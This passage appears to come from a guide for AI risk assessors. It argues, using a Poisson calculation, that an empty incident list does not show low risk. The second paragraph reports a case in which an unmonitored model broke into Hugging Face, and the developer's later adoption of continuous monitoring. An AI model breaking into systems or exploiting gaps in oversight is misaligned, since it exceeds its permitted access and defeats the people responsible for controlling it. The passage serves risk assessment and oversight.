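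The most dangerous fault is to treat "no incidents" as "no risk". It shows up as a zero or a "low" in the estimate field when the only evidence is an empty incident list. If attacks happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(no attacks) = e^(−rT)

If attacks happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years stays above 5% until rT reaches about 3. So one year without an attack is compatible with an average of almost three attacks a year, and ten years without one with an attack roughly every three and a half years. Either rate would be disastrous for a weapon that could cause a pandemic.

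The list may also be empty because nobody was looking. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since required constant monitoring for its most capable training runs. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about 20% more computing power. M's assessor should record how the developer monitors M and when that monitoring began. If staff have found nothing, he can write "no known incidents since monitoring began" in the evidence field and leave the estimate unchanged.
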